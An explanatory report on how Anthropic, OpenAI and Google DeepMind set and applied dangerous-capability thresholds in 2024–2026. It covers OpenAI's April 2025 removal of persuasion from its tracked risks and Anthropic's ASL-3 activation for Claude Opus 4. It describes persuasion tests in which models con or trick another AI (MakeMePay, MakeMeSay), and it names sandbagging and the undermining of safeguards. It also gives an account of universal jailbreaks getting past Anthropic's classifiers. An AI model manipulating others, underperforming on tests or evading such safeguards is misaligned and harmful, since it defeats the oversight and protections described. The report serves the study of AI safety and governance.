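# How frontier AI developers responded when their models first neared their own danger thresholds, 2024–2026

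## How developers' danger thresholds work

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that an AI developer defines in advance. Once a model reaches it, the developer must have the stated safeguards in place before going further. Thresholds cover severe harms such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or AI research that runs faster than people can supervise it. They apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day.

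Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, had a Frontier Safety Framework by 2024. All three were voluntary. Sixteen companies agreed to write similar frameworks in the Seoul commitments of May 2024, and California, New York and the European Union later passed laws that build on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

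For a while, models were far from the thresholds. As late as April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reported that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI expected that to change soon.

### The if-then commitment

All these policies grew from one idea, the if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped develop the idea, describes it roughly as follows: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

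The primer's main example is a model that could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The "then" requires the developer to offer such a model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice. It also requires the developer to store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. Refusal training gives no protection once the weights leak, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

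Part of the appeal of these if-then commitments is that people can sign them while disagreeing about how soon models will become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can expect safeguards by then, while a sceptic expects to pay for little beyond testing. The hard part has been agreeing on whether the "if" condition has been met.

### From threat model to safeguard

Developers begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what route, and where they would get stuck today without a capable model. Google DeepMind derives its thresholds directly from threat models. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its staff identify the main paths to severe harm, then determine the minimal set of abilities a model would need to make one possible. OpenAI also puts numbers on severe harm, which it counts as thousands of people killed or gravely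 injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Thresholds for misuse usually depend on uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with the tools they had without it. OpenAI's baseline for its biological threshold is the tools available in 2021, and Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. If they had compared each model with its predecessor instead, each might have added too little uplift to reach the threshold, however large the total became.

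The ideal test would give determined novices some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and see whether they did better than a control group with textbooks and a search engine. Nobody can run that experiment. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes the substitutes, from the most informative to the cheapest. Researchers can set novices laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, though this is slow and expensive. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, learn which steps novices find hardest, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. Or they can ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the most common method in 2024.

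Question sets are easier than the task people worry about, which is advising someone on weapons. A model that does badly on them is therefore unlikely to be much of a weapons adviser, but a high score doesn't show that a model could do the harder task.

Testers can also underestimate a model's abilities by not trying hard enough, because safety training may hide an ability that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the training) would bring out. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to test models without their harmlessness training and to allow for the tools and fine-tuning a realistic attacker could use. OpenAI likewise tests versions that almost never refuse, and treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities, since it may have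 memorised the answers from its training data.

Because models' abilities keep rising between rounds of testing, developers leave a buffer and act when a model looks near the threshold, before they have proof that it has reached it. Anthropic also required a full assessment after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or after every six months of improvements in how people fine-tune and prompt the model.

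If the developer decides to treat the model as having reached the threshold, it applies safeguards. Safeguards against misuse include refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, account monitoring, and restricting fuller access to vetted users. Others protect the model's weights. Anthropic expected its stricter standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or in closely related areas. The developer must then assess the safeguards, partly through red-teaming, in which testers try to break them.

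### The three policies side by side

The versions below were in force for many of the companies' decisions in 2025 and 2026. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | Anthropic, RSP version 2.2 (May 2025) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025) | Google, Frontier Safety Framework version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | AI Safety Levels: ASL-2 as the baseline, ASL-3 above certain thresholds | High and Critical, in three tracked categories | Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), with alert thresholds below them |
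| One threshold | Ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and use, CBRN weapons | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices "create known biological or chemical threats" | Gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| What follows | ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft | Security controls, and misuse safeguards before outside release | A safety case and a review of remaining risk before outside release; a recommended security level |
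| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" |

The three thresholds describe much the same danger, and none of them includes a number. Each company judges how much help is "significant" or "meaningful."

Anthropic modeled its safety levels on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories. By version 2.2 of the company's policy, a level described a set of safeguards, and a model "under ASL-3" was one the company protected to that standard. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a table of capability thresholds but uses the levels only for protections that already exist. For future models, it calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, rather than a fixed list of controls.

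OpenAI rates a capability High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new danger with no ready precedent. For Critical models, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. In April 2025 the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, so the framework required it to halt further development until it had. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August.

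Google DeepMind uses a two-stage trigger. An alert threshold, which may draw on test results and expert opinion, indicates that a model could reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before the next full assessment. When a model reaches this threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually involves mitigations. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold. Version 3.1 of the company's framework also added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than CCLs and cover significant harm that falls short of severe.

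The companies differ in how fully they specify who decides. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision. If they chose to deploy the model, they had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, before deploying it. Anthropic now requires explicit approval from the board and the trust when a decision to proceed rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the risk anyway.

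At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Google DeepMind describes legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not name the person or committee that makes the final decision. In every case, the company that plans to release the product also decides whether it is dangerous, though outside experts may advise.

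OpenAI's framework has a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer make its safeguards depend on what rivals do. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, provided that it says so publicly, the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind can also take other companies' public models into account when it judges how much risk a release would add.

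### Reached, not ruled out, ruled out

Testing can lead a developer to one of three findings. "Reached" means that the evidence shows the model has the dangerous ability. "Ruled out" means that the evidence shows it does not, and the argument for this finding, usually based on tests, is called a rule-out. "Not ruled out" means that the evidence supports neither conclusion. Because this last finding describes what the developer knows, it can change while the model stays the same. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capability. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did.

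When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the response depends on who carries the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the model is safe, it applies the safeguards until it can do so, but if someone must first show that the model is dangerous, it can be released without them. Unneeded safeguards cost money and block some legitimate biologists and security researchers, while leaving out needed ones could, in the worst case, lead to a great many deaths.

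Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. OpenAI's framework gives its advisers more discretion. They use "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and can find that a threshold has been crossed, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer assessment, and the full requirements apply once the assessment indicates that the model has reached the critical capability level (CCL). One of the company's lower levels includes doubt in its definition, since a model reaches it when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly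 undermine human control.

Suppose a new model passes all of its developer's quick biology tests. It explains laboratory methods and finds the mistake in a failed experiment as well as a specialist would. The developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it knows too little to help. But no trial has shown that novices get further with the model than without it. They may still lack practical skill or fail to notice when its advice is wrong.

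A developer might run a trial on harmless stand-in tasks, with 20 novices who have the model and 20 who do not. If five of those with the model succeed and three of those without it do, the measured uplift is the difference between the success rates, 25 percent minus 15 percent, or 10 percentage points. With groups this small, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −15 to +35 points, so the model might be useless to a novice, or it might more than triple the success rate. Establishing any uplift at these success rates would take several hundred participants, and someone would still have to decide whether ten points is "significant".

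These numbers are invented, but Anthropic (2026) described a real case, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, but that was not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported gave no clear answer either, and such studies take so long that a stronger model is out before they finish.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the hypothetical model would get the stricter safeguards because the company cannot show that it is below the threshold. At OpenAI, strong results on the quick tests would probably lead the advisers to declare the threshold crossed or ask for a deeper study, and the framework sets no default if that study is inconclusive. At Google DeepMind, the model would probably set off an alert, and the outcome would depend on how far from the CCL the company's experts judged it to be. The same evidence could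 therefore lead to stricter safeguards at one company and a revised alert threshold at another. Most real cases are similarly uncertain, because a model's knowledge can be tested in days but its effect on novices takes months to measure.

### What a developer can do near a threshold

A company whose model approaches one of its own thresholds has several courses open to it, and it can combine them.

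- Declare the threshold reached and apply the safeguards that go with it.
- Make a precautionary declaration, which means applying those safeguards because it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold.
- Find that the model does not meet the threshold, and carry on under the existing safeguards.
- Reword the threshold. All three companies reserve the right to revise their policies. A revision may be recalibration, when better evidence shows that the old line was badly set or badly worded, or goalpost shifting, when the point is to avoid the action that the old line would have required.
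- Drop the whole category of risk from the policy, or move it to a list that carries no binding threshold.
- Release the model and delay the report. Developers normally publish their test results in a system card or model card, which also describes the model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI's framework promises such disclosures for major deployments but sets no deadline.
- Hold the model back. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy went into some detail here. If the required safeguards were not ready, the company could use stopgaps that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or, if the weights were not secure enough, delete them. It would also pause the training of any model of equal or greater ability until its security caught up, a promise that it replaced in February 2026 with narrower ones that depend partly on its competitors.

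## OpenAI drops persuasion from its tracked risks, April 2025

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. It had tracked persuasion since the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and had rated its latest models Medium, one level below the rating that would have held up a release. Going by the published ratings, no model's release had depended on the change, but it removed a limit that later models might have reached.

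### The old persuasion scale

In the 2023 version, OpenAI tracked four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy, which is a model's ability to act and gather resources on its own. It rated each one Low, Medium, High or Critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating after safeguards was Medium or lower.

For persuasion, the levels depended on what kind of human persuasion a model could replace at almost no cost:

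- Low: a low-quality article.
- Medium: typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- High: a "country-wide change agent", able to affect elections dramatically.
- Critical: content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI called this "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

OpenAI took persuasion seriously enough to make it one of the framework's two worked examples. In the example, a newly trained model rates High for persuasion. The company delays the release until safeguards lower the rating to Medium, and it protects the weights from thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups. Around that time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *How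 OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

### How close the models came

In 2024, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers, measuring how each affected people's opinions on political topics. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive than the human writing in three of twelve cases. This result put the text version "marginally" into Medium under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

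The voice version stayed at Low. In a survey of more than 3,800 people, its audio clips shifted opinion 78 percent as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65 percent as much as conversations with a person. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later.

OpenAI rated its reasoning model o1 Medium too, as Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) note in their academic analysis, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. By early 2025 the company was using a test called ChangeMyView, named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Models wrote replies to real posts, and human graders scored these and persuasive human replies from 1 to 5, without contacting the original posters again. The result is the probability that a random reply from the model scores higher than a random human one.

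OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports win rates of roughly 80 to 90 percent for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for results well above 95 percent. A score of 85 percent means almost six wins for every loss, while 95 percent means nineteen, so the gap was wider than it looks in percentages. OpenAI concluded that o3-mini wrote about as persuasively as people do, did not outperform top human writers, and fell short of the High threshold.

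Two other tests were games against GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist and tries to persuade GPT-4o to hand over some of an imaginary $100. A version of o3-mini without safeguards got a payment in 79 percent of conversations. Deep research, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in February 2025, got one in 36 percent, and GPT-4.5, released the same month, in 57 percent. GPT-4.5 used a strategy of asking for only two or three dollars, so it was paid more often than deep research but collected less money.

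In MakeMeSay, the model being tested tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword without noticing. o3-mini succeeded 62 percent of the time, deep research 24 percent and GPT-4.5 72 percent. OpenAI (2025) reported only these two games in the persuasion section of GPT-4.5's system card. It therefore supported that Medium rating with published tests of how well the model could fool another AI, and none on people.

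The High level described influence over a whole country, which none of these tests measured. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) acknowledged that real persuasion also depends on how someone personalises a message, spreads it, and presents it to people over time. The influence operations OpenAI had caught often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. The system card also argued that deep research was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign. The models were clearly good at writing a single argument, but nobody had established how far they were from the High level.

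OpenAI wrote in both February system cards that it was reconsidering its approach "to better assess real-world persuasion risks", and seven weeks later it dropped persuasion as a tracked risk category.

### The April 2025 rewrite

Persuasion was one of many changes. The main ones were:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
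| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower after safeguards | For High models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Checking the safeguards | Repeat the capability tests on the safeguarded model | Assess each safeguard separately |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, when "available and feasible" |
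| Safety drills | At least once a year | No longer a priority |

OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, which the company based partly on a framework from Meta:

1. Plausible: there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example by killing thousands of people.
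4. Net new: people could not already cause the harm in the same way, at that scale or cost, with tools from before frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can stop it once it is under way.

Risks that could be severe but do not yet meet the criteria can become "research categories". OpenAI promises to study these, develop ways to measure them and publish summaries where feasible, but it sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. They include sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on tests, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI split the old model autonomy category, keeping AI self-improvement as a tracked risk and moving long-range autonomy and self-replication to the research list.

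OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons there. Its reasons were that the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

OpenAI also raised some thresholds and lowered others. In 2023, a model that helped an expert develop a new biological or chemical threat would have been rated High. The new High level covers only help for novices with known threats, and help for experts counts only at Critical, when the new threat is highly dangerous. In cybersecurity, the Critical level became easier to reach. The old one required a model to find working exploits "across all software projects", while the new one requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

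OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium ratings because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. A Medium rating did not block anything under the old rules, but OpenAI had written in the deep research system card that it strengthened its safeguards partly because the model was rated Medium in all four categories. The measures included new refusals for political persuasion tasks and more investigation of influence operations. The Medium ratings also let outsiders see when a model was approaching High, whereas under the new system a model has either reached High or has no rating.

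### OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", citing in particular its definition of severe harm. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher, told Axios (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025) that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI."

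The definition of harm had hardly changed, though. In 2023 OpenAI already limited the framework to risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely harm or kill many people, and it counted persuasion among them. By 2025 OpenAI no longer thought persuasion could do that much harm, but the new framework contains no analysis to support the change.

OpenAI could have made a better case from the other criteria. Influence campaigns usually build up slowly and leave time for a response, although an election is hard to rerun. Persuasion is also hard to measure, as OpenAI had just admitted. But the risk from nuclear weapons was hard to measure too, and OpenAI made that a research category. It did not do the same for persuasion, even though in February it had described the problem as a need for better assessments.

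Instead, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its other policies. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and its usage rules prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI also investigates influence operations on its platform. It argued that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level", and cited its support for state bills on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

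These measures may well do more against an actual propaganda campaign than a test score would. But they mostly restrict what users do after a model is released, and none of them requires OpenAI to hold back a model that is too persuasive. OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities, but it no longer promised to rate those abilities before each major release.

### The competitor clause

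The competitor clause was also new in this version. Its logic is that safeguards prevent less harm when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If another company sells an unprotected model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, someone whom OpenAI's model refuses can simply switch. The clause works as follows:

1. Another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in one of OpenAI's tracked categories, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
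2. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
3. It must judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment.
5. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back up that claim.

OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area, but the clause does not let it move the threshold or relax its protections elsewhere.

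Such a clause could invite a race to the bottom. The fifth condition stops OpenAI from dropping to its rival's level, but if every developer adopted the same clause, each could set its standards just above those of the least careful company, and all of them could end up with far lower standards than they started with. The third condition ought to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and each company can argue that its own contribution to the total risk is small.

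OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The duty to announce an adjustment does not apply to that step, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a decision without public notice.

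It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever invoked the clause. When OpenAI published the clause, it had not yet rated any model High, so it had little to relax. Any later use should have come with a public announcement.

### How much the new framework guarantees

Coggins and colleagues asked what the new framework would make OpenAI do. They sorted its provisions by strength, from actions it "allows" to actions it "demands", which nobody can work around, and compared the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk from the academic literature. They concluded that it "requests" evaluation of a small minority of these risks and demands evaluation of none. They also found that it encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities and lets the chief executive release more dangerous ones, especially if rivals do so.

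Agarwal's comments make clear that the narrow coverage is deliberate. Almost any voluntary policy would fail by this standard, because a company can always override a document it wrote. Two of the complaints apply equally to the 2023 version, which explicitly allowed the release of Medium models and let OpenAI's leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group. The analysis is therefore better evidence against relying on company policies in general than against the April rewrite.

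*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, calls the new framework "clearly better" than the old one, with a more sensible structure and more attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

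OpenAI saw this as one of the rewrite's strengths. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. The framework lists many possible safeguards and ways to test them, such as how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak, but OpenAI calls these lists illustrative and sets no pass mark for any of the tests. The old rule had a fixed endpoint, a Medium rating after safeguards. OpenAI considered the method behind that rating flawed, with some reason, since refusals can hide capabilities that a jailbreak would expose.

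Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, according to Fortune (2025). "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, though he was happy overall to see an update that "wasn't strictly required."

In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised to test models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Under the new version, it still tests a model that almost never refuses, but any further fine-tuning depends on the access users will have, for example when OpenAI plans to release the weights. It must also reassess a model if it later lets customers fine-tune it. Adler was right that the promise had narrowed, but the new version covers the most obvious case in which an outsider could retrain a model.

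Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes another former employee on a more basic problem: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". When Obsolete asked about a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, a spokesperson pointed to the new framework and said the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous". Both versions of the framework promised to make safety decisions visible to staff, so rewriting it would not by itself have solved the former employee's problem.

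## Anthropic activates stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter standard for preventing the misuse and theft of a model. The company had never applied this standard before. It had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but applied it as a precaution because its tests could not show that the model was safely below the threshold for help with biological weapons.

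Anthropic began preparing after it released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model was far enough below the threshold to stay on the baseline standard, ASL-2, but it had improved on some tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet determined that the model required them. It wanted the protections working before they became mandatory, and it expected the first version to need fixing.

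In its announcement, Anthropic presented the stricter protections as a choice, because its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". By launch day the same policy also required them, because Anthropic had not ruled out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could remove the protections if further tests showed that the model had not crossed it. On the same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

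### The evidence on biological weapons

The threshold concerned whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic ran its own tests only for biology. It relied on British and American government institutes for analysis of chemical weapons, and on a US nuclear security agency for nuclear and radiological weapons. The agency shared only high-level results.

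Most of the biology tests could support only the conclusion that a model had not crossed the threshold. To show that a model has crossed it, testers need harder tests, which usually involve people.

Anthropic did run one trial with people. Groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, which Anthropic chose as the comparison because the internet is the easiest alternative to get. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on how well they covered the key steps. Anthropic reported these results in the model's system card:

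| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had estimated that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the 2.8-times limit, but the company judged it too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections.

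That was a sensible reading, given how small the groups were. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same score for Opus 4 would have meant uplift of about 2.9 times. The trial also could not have shown that a model was clearly dangerous by the higher threshold of five times, because even a perfect score of 100 percent would have been only four times the control group's average.

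Other details of the trial pointed towards lower risk. Every participant made critical mistakes, including those with Opus 4. Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out, which takes materials, persistence and practical skill. Still, few companies had evidence this direct. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

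Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models for three days and advised Anthropic on whether releasing each one without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They had no set pass mark for this judgment. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of developing a weapon, although it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model was qualitatively different from any they had tested before.

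The automated tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Result that would raise concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, with five attempts allowed | Above 80% suggests ASL-3 is needed; below 50% helps rule it out | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it, but so was Sonnet 3.7 |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% | Beat them on 17, against 18 for Sonnet 3.7 |
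| Designing DNA that assembles into a virus and evades commercial screening | Doing both for at least one virus or other pathogen | Did one or the other, never both |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Matching people on all four | Matched or beat them on three |

Opus 4 was much better than its predecessor at long virology tasks but no better at answering questions about weapons. The image test was no longer useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities, because even the older model beat the experts. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this type, though it counted the image test as an exception.

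Anthropic was also unsure how much danger any of these scores indicated. Experts disagreed about how much hands-on laboratory skill matters, and the company's estimates of real-world uplift came from a probabilistic model.

Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 4 had not reached the danger threshold deserves more doubt than it received. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks, so it too was above the 50 percent line. Anthropic relied instead on the human trial and on Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 was similar to Sonnet 3.7. But participants in the trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released version.

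Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next standard up, which would have applied only if the model could substantially help a state weapons program that had its own experts. On four of six computational biology tasks, Opus 4 scored clearly below the level that would have concerned Anthropic. It did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, and an expert thought it unlikely to help specialists much with new weapons. But Anthropic called its work on these threats preliminary, and the questions about engineering organisms had no clear pass mark.

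### Safeguards against misuse

ASL-3 required Anthropic to make its systems "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, but set no numerical threshold. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to find the most likely ways AI could help someone get a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that others might read the standard as also covering unlikely routes, or as demanding perfect protection, but rejected those readings as disproportionate. Because Anthropic was interpreting its own standard, it could choose a reading that it met, but it did publish its choice.

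The company assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Its main worry was therefore the universal jailbreak, which works reliably on almost any question in a subject. Such jailbreaks were widely available for most models at the time. Anthropic used several layers of protection against them:

- Classifiers, which are separate language models, read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that could be either. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.
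- Slower and more powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards. They cannot stop an answer, but they can reveal a jailbreak that the first set missed.
- Trusted users can apply for exemptions from some of the blocking. Anthropic vets each organization's legitimacy, security and record of following the rules, and continues to monitor its use.
- A bounty program pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak.
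- Contractors search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login keys.
- When staff learn of a jailbreak, they generate many variations of it and retrain the classifiers to recognize them, which often takes 1 to 10 days.

The best evidence that the classifiers worked came from a public challenge that tested an earlier version, which guarded information about chemical weapons. Anthropic asked participants to get answers to eight dangerous questions. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, taking an average of 50 hours. At that average, the largest bounty works out to $520 an hour for a skilled tester.

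The classifiers Anthropic released were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to beat. Anthropic compared a release candidate with an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack, using prompts that had got answers out of an early version. The candidate blocked 98.3 percent of them and the older system 93.1 percent. In tests, retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, but it also raised the share of questions wrongly blocked in one set of biology problems from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

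Anthropic did not expect to stop every jailbreak. It estimated that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on one day in every 5 to 10, or less often. At the upper end, that is more than 70 days a year. This might be tolerable if an attacker needs months of steady help, but the safeguards offer much less protection if a few good answers are enough. Anthropic admitted this weakness but thought the second possibility less likely.

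### Protecting the weights

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal the model's weights, including criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate spies. It did not require this protection against governments that specifically targeted the company.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, many of them common at careful companies. Employees who want access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software. Changes to sensitive code need extra review. By launch, 5.2 percent of the staff worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that the security standard anticipated.

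The most unusual control limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a low enough limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. In a hypothetical case, copying one terabyte of weights at 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and hoped to lower them over time until undetected theft became very difficult.

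### The change to the security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that it was about to apply. The earlier version listed employees among the attackers it had to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept them on the list but added a footnote that divides insiders into two groups:

- "Basic" insiders have no access to systems that process model weights and cannot request it. The standard still had to stop them.
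- "Sophisticated" insiders have continuous access to such systems or can request it for a limited time. The standard no longer had to stop them.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it describes a person's access rather than their skill. Under this definition, an ordinary engineer who could ask for temporary access would count as sophisticated.

Anthropic called the change minor. It argued that stolen weights account for little of the risk that led it to activate ASL-3, which was that novices would use AI to make weapons. The policy also required ASL-3 security for models that could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, and the company argued that the dangers of such models did not depend on theft.

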